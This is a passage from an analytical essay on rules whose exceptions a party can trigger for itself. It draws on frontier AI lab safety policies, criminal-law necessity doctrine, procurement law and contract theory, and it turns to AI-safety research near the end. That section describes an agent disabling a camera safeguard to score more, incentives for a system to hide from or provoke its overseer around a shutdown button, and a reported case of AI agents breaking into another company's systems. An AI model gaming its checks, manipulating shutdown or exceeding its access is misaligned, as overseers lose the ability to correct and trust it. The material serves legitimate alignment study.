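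*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. A commenter on the post replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive change. Both seem right. Readers could have expected the exception, and by Achmiz's standard a written exception is better than an unwritten one. But a company also has less to explain when it uses an exception it has already written down.

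### Whether a developer can bring about its own exception

A developer that keeps its promise to delay can lose its lead by doing so, which ends the promise. Suppose that Anthropic is six months ahead, that it regards any lead under three months as insignificant, and that the safety work will take nine months. If its rivals continue at the same speed, the lead falls to three months after three months of delay, and the commitment then lapses with six months of work left. In the payoff condition p is close to 1, so the developer has little to gain from interfering.

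A company's own releases can speed this up. A strong new model shows rivals what is possible, attracts customers and investors to the field, and gives competitors outputs to study. A company that releases often will therefore tend to have closer competitors than one that doesn't, and may later cite them as the reason it can't wait. The company would normally release its models for the revenue, without considering the exception, so this is more like the maintenance team with forty faults than like sabotage.

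OpenAI can use its clause only after a rival releases something, but OpenAI's own releases could lead the rival to release sooner. If two developers both had this clause, the fourth condition should stop them from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, at least if "more protective" means more protective than the rival. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10 and both companies are at 8. If a third company releases a model at 4, the first two may drop to 5. They would then be level with each other, so neither could use the other's drop to justify going lower. But both would still have lowered their safeguards by three points because of the third company.

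The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because after someone else's dangerous release, each further release adds only a little to a total that is already high. If five developers in turn each add 5% to the risk they find, the total rises by 28%, though none of them has made a large change. Anthropic's policy has the same difficulty when it relies on marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what others already impose. To limit this problem, the company promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the board, must also both approve any decision in which marginal risk plays a major part.

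Anthropic's second promise could fail even between two careful companies. If both adopted it but neither had strong evidence about the other's safeguards, each could truthfully report that the promise's condition was not met, and neither would have to delay. They could fix this by showing each other their evidence, which Anthropic says it hopes developers will do. As of July 2026, Anthropic also said that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses and others race ahead, had not yet arisen.

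### Tests that nobody runs

Some clauses apply stricter rules when evidence is missing. Others release the company from a promise in that case, which means a developer gains by not looking for the evidence.

| Clause | Evidence it depends on | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: delay while in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | No commitment to delay |
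| Anthropic: match careful competitors | Strong evidence that all such competitors can make strong safety arguments | No commitment to delay |
| OpenAI: adjust to a careless competitor | Rigorous confirmation that the risk landscape has changed | Safeguards stay as they are |
| OpenAI: alert about a critical security violation | Conclusive finding within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Staff should pause the activity |

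The alert rule comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after some of the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Work should stop if an alert goes unanswered for 30 minutes, which makes the rule almost the opposite of the warehouse exception. Staff who want the training run to continue gain nothing by leaving an alert unanswered, but they can declare it false too readily.

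OpenAI applied a similar standard to Astra, then its next model. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, and it required its strictest security for work on the model. A significant number of tasks stayed on hold until they met the new standard. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks. The new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the work it covers. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that further evidence had confirmed the Critical rating. The precautions therefore began more than three weeks earlier than they would have if OpenAI had waited for confirmation.

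In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards, to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds. Under such a rule a developer gains nothing by skipping a test, because it needs the results to make its case. Version 3.4 of the policy recommends a similar standard for the industry, in which a developer makes a strong argument against the possibility of sabotage by its AI systems and provides more evidence "as risk becomes harder to rule out". Anthropic says that it expects to meet this standard but can't guarantee it.

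A rule that applies when a model may be dangerous still needs some evidence to trigger it. OpenAI had preliminary evidence about Astra because it had tested the model's hacking ability. A company that ran no such tests would have had no reason to apply the rule, unless its rules treated an untested model as dangerous. The list of dangers to test for also matters, because a danger that isn't on the list can't trigger a safeguard. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped "unknown unknowns" as an explicit concern, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical forum post, objects that the company would now add a danger to the framework only after someone had discovered it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that year's framework also left the response to Critical capabilities in the tracked categories unspecified, so OpenAI was still working out much of what a Critical model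 required when Astra was close to that level.

Developers can also move the threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy changed the definition of automated research to settle a disputed case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall rate of progress stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. The company decided that this would not count, arguing that progress offset in this way may well continue at the same rate. But the definition also determines when the promises to delay begin, and Anthropic, which is bound by those promises, wrote it. Unlike a carmaker's temperature window, the change appeared in a public changelog with the reasons for it. The changelog shows that Anthropic has both tightened and loosened the policy. In April it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it stopped promising to show the fully unredacted risk reports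 to all staff with regular clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees.

So far both companies have sometimes held back when they could have looked for a way around their rules. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is decent evidence that the competitor clause isn't the only thing that determines what the companies do, although the pauses followed a public incident that made it harder to carry on.

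OpenAI has since proposed rules that would make the clause less necessary. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wants leading developers to agree on shared capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that cautious companies don't lose business. Developers would first have to show that people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. If every serious competitor had to meet the same threshold, E would be much closer to R, because no company could point to a careless rival. Developers would still produce the evidence themselves unless the agreement gave someone else the right to run the tests.

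## Rules that limit who may use an exception, and for how long

A carmaker that sets the temperature range in which an exception applies can still use that exception. An armed service can also use an exception for urgent need when its own late start made the need urgent. The most direct remedy is to refuse an exception to anyone who caused the condition that triggers it. Criminal lawyers have debated this remedy for decades, because people who create their own emergencies sometimes claim the defences that emergencies give.

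### Losing a defence by causing the emergency

In most of the United States, someone who breaks the criminal law to prevent a greater harm has a defence of necessity. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, discusses a man whose camper van has a defective muffler. A spark from it starts a forest fire that threatens a town, and the man burns someone's field as a firebreak. He would have a good defence to arson if lightning had started the fire, but it is less clear that he should have one when his own van started it.

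The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, limits the necessity defence according to how much the defendant was at fault. Roughly, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and ignores it, and a negligent person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Under the Code, someone who was reckless or negligent "in bringing about the situation" can't plead necessity against a charge that requires only that degree of fault. A court could therefore convict a negligent van owner of negligently burning the field, but not of arson, which requires intent.

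State rules vary a good deal. DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, surveyed them and found that New York's rule was the most common. No state that had settled the question let people keep the defence after causing the emergency on purpose. The table applies several rules to three van owners: one who couldn't have known about the muffler, one who should have known, and one who started the forest fire so that he could burn an enemy's field.

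| Rule | Blameless owner | Negligent owner | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | No defence | No defence | No defence |
| New York | Defence | No defence | No defence |
| Arizona | Defence | Defence | No defence |
| Model Penal Code | Defence | Defence to arson, but not to negligent burning | Disputed |
| Robinson's proposal | Defence | Defence, but liable for negligently causing the burning | Defence, but liable for intentionally causing the burning |
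| DeGirolami's proposal | Defence | Defence | Presumed to have no defence |

Colorado's rule requires the least proof, because any contribution to the emergency bars the owner from the exception, whatever the owner knew or intended. It is also the hardest on people who did nothing wrong. Wisconsin has kept an even older test that counts only natural forces. Under such a rule, a warehouse robot could use its exception after a lightning strike, but not after a worker parked a forklift in the path of the signal.

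Robinson uses the muffler to illustrate a problem with rules based on fault. The owner might be negligent about having a bad muffler, or about the chance of a spark, of a forest fire, or of a fire that threatens a town and makes a firebreak necessary. The Model Penal Code doesn't specify which of these matters. It also mentions only recklessness and negligence, so on a literal reading the schemer keeps a defence that the careless owner loses. DeGirolami reads it more sensibly, as refusing the defence whenever the fault in causing the emergency matches the fault the offence requires.

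### Judging the earlier act separately

Robinson would let all three owners keep the defence for burning the field, and then judge each of them for starting the forest fire. That judgment depends on the owner's state of mind about the field when he started the fire. The owner who started it to get the field burned is guilty of intentionally causing the burning.

He argues that once the forest is on fire, everyone is better off if somebody burns the field, no matter who does it. If the owner has no defence, he has less reason to save the town, and the farmer could lawfully stop him from trying. A neighbour who lit the same field beside him would be acting lawfully while the owner committed a crime. If the owner keeps the defence, he still has good reason to act, because he may be liable for the town as well if he lets it burn.

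The earlier act can also be a failure to take a precaution. In one of Robinson's examples, a police officer with poor eyesight leaves his glasses off, wrongly believes that a man he is arresting is threatening him with a gun, and shoots him dead. The officer sincerely believed this when he fired, so Robinson asks whether he knew of the risk when he left the glasses off. An operator that sends out a robot with a dirty scanner is in much the same position.

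In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, Alexander (2011) concludes that no theoretical problem remains. A person can be culpable for one act and blameless for a later one, and the later act does not affect whether the earlier one was culpable. He thinks the Model Penal Code comes close to getting this right, whereas Robinson complains that it treats the same issue differently across five defences.

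Proof remains a practical problem under Robinson's proposal, because jurors would have to decide what somebody was thinking earlier about an offence that hadn't happened yet. He cites a study in which individual jurors understood only about 53% of their instructions, and concedes that the most promising solutions run into constitutional difficulties. A later article, *Culpably Creating the Conditions of Justified Acts*, bases culpability on the actor's own estimate of the probabilities. A company may have recorded this estimate in an email or a risk assessment, but a trained robot may have no estimate that anyone can read.

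### The case for refusing the defence

DeGirolami argues that the two acts can't be separated so cleanly. His main example, adapted from a case he argued for the prosecution, involves a drunk man, Joe, whose girlfriend Jane has a serious head wound. She says he stabbed her with a broken bottle, and he says he bumped into her by accident. He can't find a phone, so he drives her to hospital. On Robinson's approach he has a defence to drunk driving even if he stabbed her deliberately, and the court can punish the stabbing separately. DeGirolami objects that calling an act justified expresses approval of it, and that whether people approve of the drive depends partly on how Jane was injured.

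DeGirolami also accuses Robinson of inconsistency about schemers. Robinson describes a man who writes a false letter to provoke a violent acquaintance into attacking him, so that he can kill the acquaintance in self-defence. Sending the letter is not itself a crime, and Robinson considers the killing justified, so DeGirolami asks which act the court is punishing. Robinson answers that intent can make a lawful act criminal. For example, someone carrying ordinary tools is guilty of attempted burglary if he means to break in with them. This seems a good enough answer about schemers, but it doesn't address the point about approval.

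Rather than an absolute bar, DeGirolami proposes a presumption that people lose the defence if they caused the emergency through purposeful, knowing or reckless criminal conduct. They could rebut this with some evidence that they had no such fault, that their conduct didn't directly cause the emergency, or that the harm they avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the harm they did. The prosecution would then have to disprove the justification beyond reasonable doubt. One problem is that someone who schemes to create an emergency can meet the comparison of harms more easily by endangering a whole town than by endangering a shed, although the jury can still count the scheming against him.

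According to Christopher (2011), in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, Finkelstein and Katz argue in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* that whether a plan is permissible as a whole decides whether each part is. On this view, a killing that would normally count as self-defence is wrong if it belongs to a scheme to provoke the attack. A normally wrongful act can become permissible if it carries out a threat meant to deter wrongdoing.

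Christopher objects that a single act can belong to both a deterrent plan and a contrived defence. Someone might threaten to kill a thief, expecting this will probably deter him but hoping it will provoke him into a fight. If the thief attacks and dies, the killing is part of both plans, so the theory gives both answers. Similarly, an armed force could announce that its drones will choose their own targets if they lose contact, to discourage jamming, while hoping that the enemy jams them anyway.

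### The three positions in the warehouse

Nobody developed these theories for robots, and legal fault belongs to the operator. The theories still lead to different designs for the robot that loses its signal behind the steel racks.

Under an outright bar, the robot may not enter the aisle after any loss of signal on the route behind the racks. It makes no deliveries while the signal is down, so that route yields 0.58 × 10 − 0.6 = 5.2 an hour, compared with 10.08 on the ordinary route. Training would therefore steer the robot away from the racks without anyone having to detect or penalise the detour. But if a spill closes the ordinary route, the robot has to go behind the racks and stands still 42% of the time, even though it did not choose that route. If it loses the signal while blocking a fire exit, the bar keeps it there, putting people at risk who had nothing to do with the detour.

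If the company follows Robinson and Alexander, the robot may enter, and the company penalizes it for the detour. The detour gains 1.0 delivery an hour overall, so with a 0.3 chance of detection the penalty must be worth more than about 3.3 deliveries, and it must count against the score the robot trains on. Judging the detour strictly as of the time of the choice makes it equally wrong when the signal happens to hold, so the inspector can apply the penalty from the route record alone.

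Under DeGirolami's presumption, a robot behind the racks may not enter unless there is evidence that it should, for example that the usual route is closed, the handset's battery is dead or a fire exit is blocked. This is the most accurate of the designs, but somebody other than the robot has to supply the evidence while the signal is down.

Whether to restrict who may use a fallback should probably depend on what the fallback is for. If it only speeds up deliveries, barring some users is simple and does little harm when it is a mistake. If it protects people, it should stay available to everyone, and the penalty should apply to whatever caused the fallback to be triggered.

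A bar that applies only to the robot also does not cover an operator who moves the transmitter into a corner with bad reception. The robot did not cause the bad reception, so it keeps the exception, and the company gets the extra deliveries. Robinson's approach handles this case well, because Robinson would also hold the schemer liable if a neighbour burned the field for him. A bar can do the same if it covers triggers caused by anyone who profits from the exception.

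### Police, states and government buyers

Other areas of law avoid asking about earlier states of mind by using tests that are easier to apply. Police normally need a warrant to enter a home, but there is an exception when evidence is about to disappear. In *Kentucky v. King* (2011), police chasing a suspected drug dealer smelled marijuana at an apartment door, knocked loudly and announced themselves. They heard movement, took this for the destruction of evidence, and broke in. They found drugs, although the man they were chasing had gone into a different apartment.

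Kentucky's highest court had thrown out the evidence because the officers should have foreseen that knocking would create the emergency. The US Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. It held that police may use the exception unless they created the emergency by violating, or threatening to violate, the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. People with drugs often try to destroy them when the police arrive, so a foreseeability test would have ruled out a lot of ordinary police work. The Court also declined to examine the officers' motives, so only their conduct at the door has to be proved. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, feared that police could now routinely avoid getting warrants in drug cases. The state still lost when the case went back to Kentucky, because it had not proved that anyone was destroying evidence.

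Under a similar test, the warehouse robot would lose the exception if it switched off its receiver, which its rules forbid, but would keep it if it drove behind the racks by a permitted route. The test is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on motive or foresight, but for the same reason it works only against methods that someone prohibited in advance.

International law has a broader restriction. Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state can't plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity", even unintentionally. The Commission's commentary adds that the contribution must be substantial. This limit is sensible because most governments have contributed in some way to their own crises.

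Two tribunals applied this rule to Argentina's economic collapse of 2001 and reached opposite results. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected the plea of necessity, partly because government policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the tribunal accepted the plea for part of the crisis and noted that the investors had not proved that Argentina had contributed. When the causes of a financial crisis are hard to separate, the result can depend heavily on which side has to prove them.

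The articles also leave open whether a state must pay compensation when its plea succeeds. A deduction for using an exception requires no inquiry into causes. Suppose the company deducts 3 deliveries from the robot's score for every hour under the exception, equal to the harm to people in the aisle in the earlier example. E falls from 14 to 11, and the robot no longer gains from the detour. But the deduction also applies to losses the robot had no part in, which gives the robot or its operator a reason to hide them.

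US federal agencies must normally let firms compete for contracts, with an exception for needs of "unusual and compelling urgency". By law, an agency can't use its own lack of advance planning as a reason to skip competition. A firm that lost the chance to bid can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. The GAO looks at when the agency knew of the need and what it did about it, but doesn't require perfect planning. This rule is a good model for exceptions in organisations, because dates in files are much easier to prove than motives, and rivals have a reason to look for violations. Under a similar rule, an armed service that started a weapons programme two years late would find it harder to obtain the waiver for urgent military need.

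### Checking when checks are expensive

All of these rules need somebody to establish what happened, which takes time and money. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor who can't see how much a project has earned without paying for an audit. If the entrepreneur's payment varied with unaudited reports, he would always report the figure that cost him least. When audits can't be random, the best contract is therefore an ordinary loan, with a fixed payment and an audit, in the form of bankruptcy, whenever the entrepreneur says he can't pay.

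One way to police an exception is to leave normal operation alone and check every claim that the trigger holds. This is practical if claims are rare, but it stopped being practical in the hospital where staff used emergency access all the time. The checks are also hard to sustain. If they work, everyone is honest and the audits never find a false claim, so a manager looking for savings may cut them. People then lose the reason to be honest that the audits gave them.

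An audit of the trigger also can't catch the detour, because the signal really is lost behind the racks. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, study this harder problem, in which a party can spend money to change what others observe. The remedy is to make the outcome depend less on the observation, so that changing the observation isn't worth the expense. Even the best contract may allow some falsification, because preventing all of it would lose too much of the contract's benefit.

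For the warehouse robot, the detour loses 0.6 deliveries an hour and adds 0.40 hours under the exception, so it increases total deliveries only if E exceeds R by more than 0.6 / 0.40 = 1.5. The company can therefore safely allow 11.5 deliveries an hour under the exception. A false log entry takes almost no time to write, so preventing false entries by lowering E would require reducing it to 10. The company would do better to use a lower E against detours and check the broker's connection notices to guard against false entries.

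*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) models an agent that knows more than the rule-setter and always wants to go further than is justified, such as a government that wants to overspend. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent may do as it likes up to the limit. To exceed it, the agent must submit to an audit and may then go only as far as the audit shows is justified.

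Suppose a warehouse operator wants its robots to run without clearance for as many hours as possible, up to five a day. One hour is enough on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth a serious fault justifies five. Each unnecessary hour does 2 units of harm, and each hour short of five on a day with a serious fault does 3.

- With no limit, the operator takes five hours every day, and the average loss is 0.9 × 4 × 2 = 7.2 a day.
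- With a fixed limit of one hour, the average loss is 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2 a day.
- With the same limit and audited requests for more, the only loss is one audit every ten days.

The escape clause is better than the fixed limit if an audit costs less than 12 units. On an ordinary day the operator gains nothing by asking for more, because the audit would show that one hour was enough. The limit therefore prevents most of the unnecessary hours without an audit, and the company audits mainly on the days when a fixed limit would do the most damage. When audits are more expensive, Halac and Yared show that it can be better to audit only middle-sized requests. The agent is then allowed to take very large actions without an audit, because an agent without a real need would not want to go that far.

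### Time limits and caps

Where nobody has the resources to investigate causes, a rule can limit how much anyone gains from an exception. A time limit on each use lowers q, the share of time spent under the exception. Suppose the signal behind the racks drops for 25 unbroken minutes each hour, and the exception expires after six minutes, when the robot must stop until the signal returns. The robot works normally for 58% of the hour, enters slowly for 10% and stands still for the rest. It makes 5.8 + 1.4 − 0.6 = 6.6 deliveries, so the detour no longer increases deliveries. On the ordinary route the signal is down for little more than a minute an hour, so the limit makes no difference.

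Time limits fail when someone can restart the clock, as with the nuclear plants that could alternate between two faults. If the robot can drive briefly into reception every six minutes, it can avoid most of the limit's effect. Limits also hurt people with honest problems that last longer than expected. A repair crew with ten minutes left may declare a half-tested part fixed, which is worse than a late repair. US procurement law has a softer limit. An urgent contract awarded without normal competition may last only as long as the urgent need requires, and no more than a year unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances.

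A cap on total use limits q however the uses are divided up. If the robot may use the exception for at most 3% of its hours, a detour can add only one percentage point to the natural 2%. That gains 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 deliveries, but the detour loses 0.6 if the robot takes it all the time. Taking the detour only until the cap runs out would still give a small total gain. Enforcing the cap requires counting the hours, but not finding out why the signal was lost.

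Someone other than the operator has to keep the count, because an operator close to the cap has a reason to stop logging losses. Bad luck can also use up the whole allowance. In a month of 720 working hours, a 3% cap allows 21.6 hours, so one antenna that fails for a full day exceeds it. People can also treat the cap as an entitlement. A manager with ten hours left on the last day of the month may see no reason to leave them unused. A cap therefore works better if exceeding it leads to an audit, as in the rule that Halac and Yared recommend, than if exceeding it simply stops the robot.

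### Reports and repair duties

Requiring a report after each use raises d, the chance that someone notices a pattern, and adds a little paperwork to c. This suits emergencies because nobody has to wait for permission. US agencies that use the urgency exception must publish their justification within 30 days of awarding the contract, which lets competitors check it.

Workers won't reliably report using an exception if reporting gets them into trouble. Suppose G is the questioning and blame a worker faces for a reported use, H is the penalty for an unreported use that someone discovers, and u is the chance of discovery. The worker is better off reporting only if G is less than uH. If only one unreported use in ten is discovered, H must be more than ten times G. Raising the penalty for the use itself raises G and so discourages reporting. A strict rule can therefore leave a warehouse dangerous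 while its log shows no problems.

American aviation lowers G by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. If a pilot reports a violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty for it. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Like Robinson, this separates innocent from blameworthy conduct, but it gives the person who knows the facts a reason to come forward. Another option is to take the choice away from the reporter, as the VDA interface does with broken connections.

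A repair duty mainly changes c, which is negative for a robot that leaves a lost signal unrepaired. If the robot may enter only after trying to reconnect, it no longer saves time by staying where it is. A successful attempt also lowers q, because it ends the exception. The equivalent for a maintenance team is a deadline for repairing each known fault, with the exception unavailable until someone has repaired it.

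A robot that must "try to reconnect" can comply by reversing ten centimetres and trying once, so the rule should specify how far it must reverse and for how long it must try. A deadline for every known fault also gives the team a reason not to look for faults, so someone outside the team should check for them. Each duty must fall on whoever can carry it out. A robot can reverse two metres to reconnect, but a person has to change the battery in the overseer's handset.

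## Building and training systems that gain nothing from an exception

Caps, penalties and repair duties do not remove the robot's gain from a lost signal, and they depend on people to count, check and punish. Designers can also change the robot or the exception so that there is nothing to gain. In the payoff condition, (q − p)(E − R) > c + dF, the left side is zero or less if nobody can raise the chance of the trigger or if the fallback earns no more than the rule. If designers cannot achieve either, they can still change what the system values or how it learns.

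### A sensor out of reach

The warehouse exception depends on the robot's own radio, which the robot can carry out of range. The company could fix a receiver to the wall at the mouth of the aisle and apply the exception only when that receiver has also received no signal from the handset for 60 seconds. The robot would then gain nothing by driving behind the racks, because the wall receiver would still pick up the signal.

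This slightly reduces deliveries. Suppose half of the natural 2% comes from flat handset batteries, which silence both radios, and half from forklifts that block only the robot's radio. When a forklift blocks its radio, the robot has neither clearance nor an exception, so it stands still. The ordinary route now yields 9.8 + 0.14 = 9.94 deliveries an hour, down from 10.08. The route behind the racks yields 5.8 + 0.14 − 0.6 = 5.34. The company loses 0.14 deliveries an hour but no longer has to inspect routes.

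But the robot and the receiver are in the same building, and a robot can park in front of a receiver. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a way of training agents, illustrates the problem with a small game called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a board of 16 squares pushes boxes into a hole, earning 1 point per box and losing 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the game as soon as a box goes in, so the agent is meant to score only once. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, the game continues and it can score twice. If the honest way takes 5 steps and blocking the camera takes 15, the agent earns 0.95 for the first and 1.85 for the second.

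Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a small neural network learned to block the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated from the project's released data that by the end of training it did so 91.5% of the time and played as intended 7.7% of the time. This is a self-caused trigger, since the agent disabled a safeguard and gained from its failure. It is weak evidence about language models in real jobs, because those models have far more options and meet far more obstacles. But it shows that putting the sensor outside the agent isn't enough if the agent can move things around the sensor.

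Two receivers on opposite walls would defeat one robot, though perhaps not a fleet that had trained together. Separating a software agent from the program that checks its connection is harder, because the two often run on the same machine. It is better to run the check on a server where the agent has no account, and the message broker in the VDA interface already works roughly this way.

### What would have happened anyway

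The exception can also depend on what would have happened without the system's interference. Armstrong and colleagues propose this remedy for riggable learning, using the example of a goal written in an envelope. If the agent must pursue the goal that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change that goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write something, but what it writes has no bearing on the goal.

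In the warehouse, the robot would be allowed to enter slowly whenever the signal would have failed on the ordinary route. A receiver on that route could detect this. The exception then applies for the same 2% of hours wherever the robot drives, so q equals p by definition.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on their grid with the two parents. They set walking to the mother as the default course, so her answer counted whichever parent the agent asked. The agent that had avoided its parents to keep a convenient goal no longer had a reason to do so, and it went straight for the stethoscope. In another version, an independent coin toss decided each parent's answer. The ordinary agent learned to ask the father, who stood nearer, and earned an average of 5.2 by its own measure but only 2.45 by the mother's. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

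The comparison makes the remedy look slightly better than it is, because the mother's answer is correct only because the researchers chose it as the default. Somebody has to choose a default in the warehouse too. If the company chose the route behind the racks, the robot would have its exception 42% of the time without anyone interfering. The default also needs a starting point. If the robot left a pallet in front of the receiver yesterday, it changed what would happen on the ordinary route today, so the comparison has to start before the pallet was left there. The further back it starts, the more guesswork it involves. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the designers may even have to define what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

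### A fallback that earns no more than the rule

The company can leave the trigger unchanged and lower E. If the robot drives slowly enough during a lost signal to make 10 deliveries an hour, E equals R, and the detour brings no gain, only a loss of 0.6. False log entries and misread silences also bring no gain, since their only benefit came through E. The company loses 4 deliveries an hour in 2% of hours, an average of 0.08 an hour, which is less than the wall receiver costs.

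But R might drop from 10 to 6 on a busy shift, when the overseer answers more slowly. A fallback worth 10 would then be worth 4 more than the rule, and the detour would again gain 0.40 × 4 − 0.6 = 1.0. The company could set the fallback to match its worst shift, but that would waste time on all the others. Or it could tie the robot's speed during an outage to its pace over the previous hour, which has the further advantage that an operator who understaffs the handset also slows the fallback.

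Having the robot stop whenever the signal fails would directly lose only 0.2 deliveries an hour, but it has two other drawbacks. A stopped robot can be dangerous, for example at a fire exit. Other people can also gain from the exception even though the robots don't, because anyone who can cause the trigger can switch off the machines. A thief who wants the robots out of the way, or a worker who wants a quiet aisle, only has to jam the radio. Ten minutes of jamming would stop a fleet of 20 robots and lose the company about 33 deliveries.

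A better fallback for this warehouse is useful work that needs no clearance. The robot backs out of the aisle, if the way is clear, and moves goods around a part of the building that people don't enter. If this work is worth 6 deliveries an hour, jamming loses the company 4 deliveries per robot-hour instead of 10, and the robot still has no reason to seek out bad reception.

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ask for three things before a company gives an AI system more freedom: a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person to escalate to. For the robot, these could be the wall receiver's 60 seconds of silence, the retreat from the aisle and the shift supervisor. Their framework is conceptual and has not been tested in a trial, but many of the exceptions described so far lack at least one of the three. The US rule for urgent military need,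 for instance, doesn't define its trigger.

### Making the system indifferent

Slowing the robot removes an incentive but reduces deliveries. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a way to remove the incentive by changing only how the system values the outcome. In its example, an AI system is wired with explosives and a person has a finger on the detonator. If the system prefers not to blow up, it has reason to seize the detonator before doing anything the person would object to. If it is indifferent to the explosion, seizing the detonator gains it nothing and could go wrong.

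The construction starts from the system's original valuation of outcomes, u, and an event X that may or may not occur. Take all the possible futures that share the same history up to the moment of X. Let U(E₁) be the average value of those in which X occurs and U(E₀) the average of those in which it doesn't. The new valuation v is the same as u when X doesn't occur. When it does,

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

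The average of v over the futures with X is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which is U(E₀). The expected value is therefore the same whether or not X happens, so the system gains nothing by making X more or less likely.

For the robot, X is the loss of the signal, U(E₁) is 14 and U(E₀) is 10. The compensating term is −14 + 10 = −4 for each hour under the exception. The ordinary route is now worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (14 − 4) = 10, and the route behind the racks is worth 10 − 0.6 = 9.4. The robot still drives at full exception speed, so the company keeps all 14 deliveries. The robot also has reason to work well while the signal is down, because an hour with 15 deliveries counts as 11 and an hour with 13 counts as 9. The term adjusts to a busy shift, when R is 6 and the term becomes −8, because it compares futures with the same history.

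The payoff has to be about right. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) show this for a shutdown button in *Corrigibility*. Their agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent values its normal work as usual and gets a fixed payoff for shutting down if the button has been pressed. *Corrigibility* proves that the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press if the payoff is too low, or to cause the press if it is too high.

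Suppose the robot makes 10 deliveries if nobody presses its button, and there is a 0.3 chance that the overseer will press it. By giving up one delivery, the robot can either hide, which lowers the chance to 0.1, or misbehave to provoke the overseer, which raises it to 0.6.

| Payoff for shutting down | Carry on as normal | Hide | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
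| 20 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 15.6 |

Soares and colleagues set the payoff equal to the most the agent could have earned without a press, which here is 10. With these numbers, carrying on as normal is best for any payoff between 5.5 and about 11.3, so a rough estimate of the right payoff is enough. If interfering takes almost no effort, as is often the case for software, that range shrinks almost to a single value.

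*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building systems whose goal is to be shut down, so that one that escaped human control would switch itself off before it hurt anyone. The paper accepts that such a system could have reason to manipulate people into pressing the button, but argues that this is less serious than it looks. That may be right for a robot that can reach its own switch, but a robot that can't reach it has the incentive that appears when the payoff is 20.

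### What indifference leaves out

A robot that is indifferent to whether its radio works won't drive behind the racks to lose the link, but it also won't reverse two metres to recover it if reversing takes any time. The problem is worse when the robot has to stop if it is uncertain. The robot whose position check fails 10% of the time would get a compensating term of +10 for each hour it has to stand still. That removes the gain from loosening the threshold, but it also removes the gain from cleaning the scanner, which used to be 0.8 deliveries an hour for an effort of 0.5, so the robot leaves the scanner dirty.

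*Human Control* (2023) describes the aim of indifference as an agent with no incentive to seek or avoid shutdown. An agent can meet that aim while neglecting its shutdown switch, which falls short of what researchers wanted. Soares and colleagues say that a correctable system should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch as the first aim. The obvious fix is a separate reward for a working radio, but somebody then has to decide how much a working radio is worth, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

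It also matters when the comparison is made. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that credits the system, for shutting down, with whatever it would expect from continuing once somebody is in a position to press the button. Suppose a robot would make 10 deliveries if the overseer stayed away, but only 4 once the overseer is standing in the aisle with a hand on the button, even if the overseer never presses it. The naive version credits the robot with 4 deliveries for shutting down, so the robot is indifferent to the press but still gains 6 by keeping the overseer out of the aisle. The paper suggests crediting the system with what it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

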